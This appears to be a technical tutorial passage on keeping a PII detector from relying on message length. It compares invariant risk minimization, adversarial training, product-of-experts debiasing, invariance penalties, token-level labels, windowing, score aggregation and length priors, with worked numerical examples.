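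*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that in a linear model, IRM succeeds if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features, and otherwise relies on those features. Two offices could be enough if only length varied between them, but offices also differ in greetings, signatures and subjects. For nonlinear models, the paper shows that a classifier can nearly satisfy IRM on the training data and still get almost everything wrong when the shortcut reverses. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues) reports that IRM can also degrade sharply when the spurious correlation is very strong.

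The main attraction of IRM is that nobody has to name the shortcut, but this matters little when the shortcut is known to be length. Dranker and colleagues show how to build environments for a known shortcut by sorting examples with a model whose only input is that shortcut, but a team that can sort its messages by length can also balance them by length. Grunenwald and colleagues did not compare IRM with balancing.

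### Training against a length predictor

In adversarial training, a second model, the adversary, tries to predict a message's length from the detector's internal activations. The detector minimises

L_PII − λ L_length

where L_PII is its own loss and L_length is the adversary's. The adversary meanwhile tries to make L_length small. The detector therefore gains by removing whatever the adversary uses. This needs only the length of each message, which a program can count.

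Adversarial training has the same problem as erasing length from the activations, because PII itself predicts length in the training data. The detector could prevent the adversary from predicting length only by removing information about whether a message contains PII, which is what it is supposed to report. Arjovsky and colleagues point out more generally that forcing features to have the same distribution in every environment can impose the wrong kind of invariance, because the true cause of the label may vary between environments.

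Training the adversary separately on messages with PII and messages without it avoids the worst of this problem. The method is still imperfect because a long letter often contains more personal details than a short note, so the adversary could estimate length from the number of details. An adversary's failure to predict length is also weak evidence that the detector no longer encodes it, since a larger probe might still find it. The padding test is a better check because it measures the detector's verdicts.

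### Letting a length-only model take the blame

A product of experts combines the detector with a model that sees only the shortcut. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), the combined prediction is softmax(log p + log b), where p contains the detector's probabilities and b those of the shortcut model. With two classes, the log-odds simply add, and the loss on a message is

ln(1 + e^(−y(f + g)))

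where f is the detector's log-odds, g is the length-only model's, and y is +1 for PII and −1 otherwise. After training, the team discards g and uses f alone.

The two-input detector shows why this works. The length-only model gives log-odds of 2.2 for long messages and −2.2 for short ones, so before the detector has learned anything, the combination gives the wrong label a probability of 10% on aligned messages and 90% on conflicting ones. The detector's gradient for length is then

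0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The content input is only ±0.1 and agrees with the label 99% of the time, so its gradient is

0.1 × 0.98 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.018

On balanced data this gradient starts at 0.049, so the detector learns content more slowly. But length doesn't help it predict the label, and with enough training it learns the full 4.6 for content.

*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) also describes a simpler version, which weights each example by one minus the probability the shortcut model gives the correct label. Here the weights are 0.9 for examples the shortcut model gets wrong and 0.1 for those it gets right, the same nine-to-one ratio that balancing the four groups produces.

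The derivation assumes that, among messages with the same label, length is independent of everything else the detector uses. This assumption doesn't hold when letters contain more personal details than short notes. The method also fails if length separates the classes perfectly, because the length-only model then leaves no error for the detector to learn from.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied the method to reward models. Their shortcut model was a small language model that read the text with random noise added, which they expected to push it towards simple patterns such as length. The rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one based on LLaMA. At each model size they tested, the shortcut model's accuracy was within a point of the main model's, so it may have learned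 some of what makes an answer good as well as its length. A PII team can avoid this by giving the length-only model only the token count. A small decision tree would work because it does not assume a straight-line relationship with length, an assumption that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises in earlier corrections for length.

### Penalising a change in score

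If the team has a message x and a padded copy x′, it can add the penalty

λ (f(x) − f(x′))²

to the ordinary loss. This comes closest to the definition of invariance, because it compares two lengths of the same message. The ordinary loss is essential, since a detector that gives every message the same score has no penalty at all. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, point out that it is very hard to turn a 100-word answer into an equivalent one of 50 words. Padding a message with harmless sentences is much easier, so PII detection suits this penalty unusually well.

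Without pairs, the team can compare whole distributions of scores. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For PII, the comparison should be within each label:

MMD(short with PII, long with PII) + MMD(short without PII, long without PII)

In the simplest version, each term is the squared difference between two averages. If the averages are flagging rates, the detector that flags 60% and 99% of the PII messages and 2% and 30% of the harmless ones would have a penalty of 0.39² + 0.28² = 0.23. Training would use the detector's scores instead, because they change smoothly. Developers compute the penalty on small batches, and a random batch of 100 would contain only about five short messages with PII. Drawing equal numbers from each group gives a steadier estimate, but it also balances the data,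 which may account for much of the benefit.

Wang and colleagues divided answers into length bins and penalised differences between every pair of bins. Stronger penalties made their reward models rank shorter answers higher. The same approach had very uneven results on other shortcuts. In restaurant reviews where a topic such as food predicted praise, the within-label penalty raised average accuracy on reviews mentioning the topic from 70% to 99%. In film reviews, it reduced the measured bias but lowered the corresponding accuracy from 74% to 58%. A smaller gap between groups therefore doesn't by itself show that a detector has improved.

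Penalising only the correlation between score and length is weaker still, because a detector could favour medium-length messages and show no overall correlation. *CoLD* (2025), which uses correlation penalties when scoring steps in mathematical reasoning, warns that such penalties alone can produce a scorer that ignores whether a step is correct.

For a shortcut as easy to measure as length, a product of experts or a paired penalty looks more practical than IRM or adversarial training. Neither has a published test on PII detection, so balanced data is the baseline for judging them.

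### Labels for tokens and windows for text

Designing the detector to label each token can make message length less useful, because training then rewards finding the PII itself. The 57-word complaint about the desk lamp contains six words of PII, the name and address. A detector that responded to the message's length by marking every word would be wrong on the other 51. Length could still make the detector slightly more likely to mark doubtful words, but it cannot indicate which words to mark. Token-level labels take longer to annotate, and the detector may learn a different shortcut, such as marking whatever comes at the end of an email.

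Fixed windows, which Privacy Filter and Rakuten's probes use, hide a message's total length by letting the detector read only part of it at a time. This works only if the message fills the window. A 13-token message and a 65-token one each fit in a single 128-token window, so the detector can still tell them apart by length. Windows therefore help with long texts such as letters and pasted logs, but hardly at all with the two length groups in the 10,000 messages.

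Windows also need their own labels. If a letter is split into 20 windows and only one contains an address, labeling all 20 "PII" would teach the detector that 19 windows of harmless text are personal. A program can work out the correct label for each window from token labels.

### Combining the scores

The detector then has to combine the token scores into one classification, and this step can make the result depend on message length again. Suppose each harmless token scores 0.1 and a single PII token scores 10.

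| Message | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, with PII | 10.9 | 1.09 | 10 |
| 200 tokens, with PII | 29.9 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 10 tokens, without PII | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 200 tokens, without PII | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the sum, the long harmless message scores higher than the short one with PII. The mean removes that error but dilutes the PII in a long message until the message is hard to distinguish from harmless text. Averaging a model's internal activations instead of its final scores doesn't hide length either. Grunenwald and colleagues explain that averaged activations tend to get smaller as a text gets longer, and their linear classifier used such averages when it learned the length shortcut in film plots.

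The maximum looks ideal in the table because every harmless token has the same score. Real scores vary, and a longer message has more chances of a high one. As calculated earlier, an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each harmless window becomes about 18% over 20 windows. Errors in one letter are probably related, for example because the same order number appears several times, which would make the true figure lower. To keep the false-alarm rate for a 20-window letter at 1%, the team would need a rate of about 0.05% per window, and that stricter threshold would miss more PII in letters. The maximum is still the best default of the three, since one phone number is enough to make a message personal, but the team should measure false alarms separately by number of windows.

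### Adding length back as a prior

Length can be genuine evidence, and a team may want to use it. The safest way is to keep the content score free of length and add a separate length-based prior that people can inspect, change or switch off. The derivation behind the product of experts shows that the odds from length and content multiply if the two are independent given the label.

Suppose a detector trained on balanced data gives a message an 80% chance of containing PII, or odds of 4 to 1. In one channel, 5% of short messages and 40% of long ones contain PII. Multiplying the detector's odds by the channel's odds for each length gives 4 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.21 for a short message, a 17% chance, and 4 × 0.40/0.60 = 2.7 for a long one, a 73% chance. When the detector moves to another channel, the team can replace the 5% and 40% with that channel's rates without retraining the detector.

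Multiplying by the full prior also relies on the independence assumption. If long letters score higher because they contain more personal details, the content score already reflects some of the evidence in their length, and multiplying by the full prior counts that evidence twice. The team can instead use labelled messages from the channel to estimate how much length adds once the content score is known. Length may add almost nothing unless the detector processed only part of the message.

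A length correction can also fail on new data. When Fein and colleagues tested their correction for reward models on a different benchmark, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.37 to 0.44 in one model and did not change significantly in the others.

The prior also affects which messages the detector gets wrong. At a 50% threshold, it would not flag the short message in the example, although the wording alone gave that message an 80% chance of containing PII. A team that wants to protect short messages equally can flag messages by the content score and use the combined score only to decide which ones reviewers read first.
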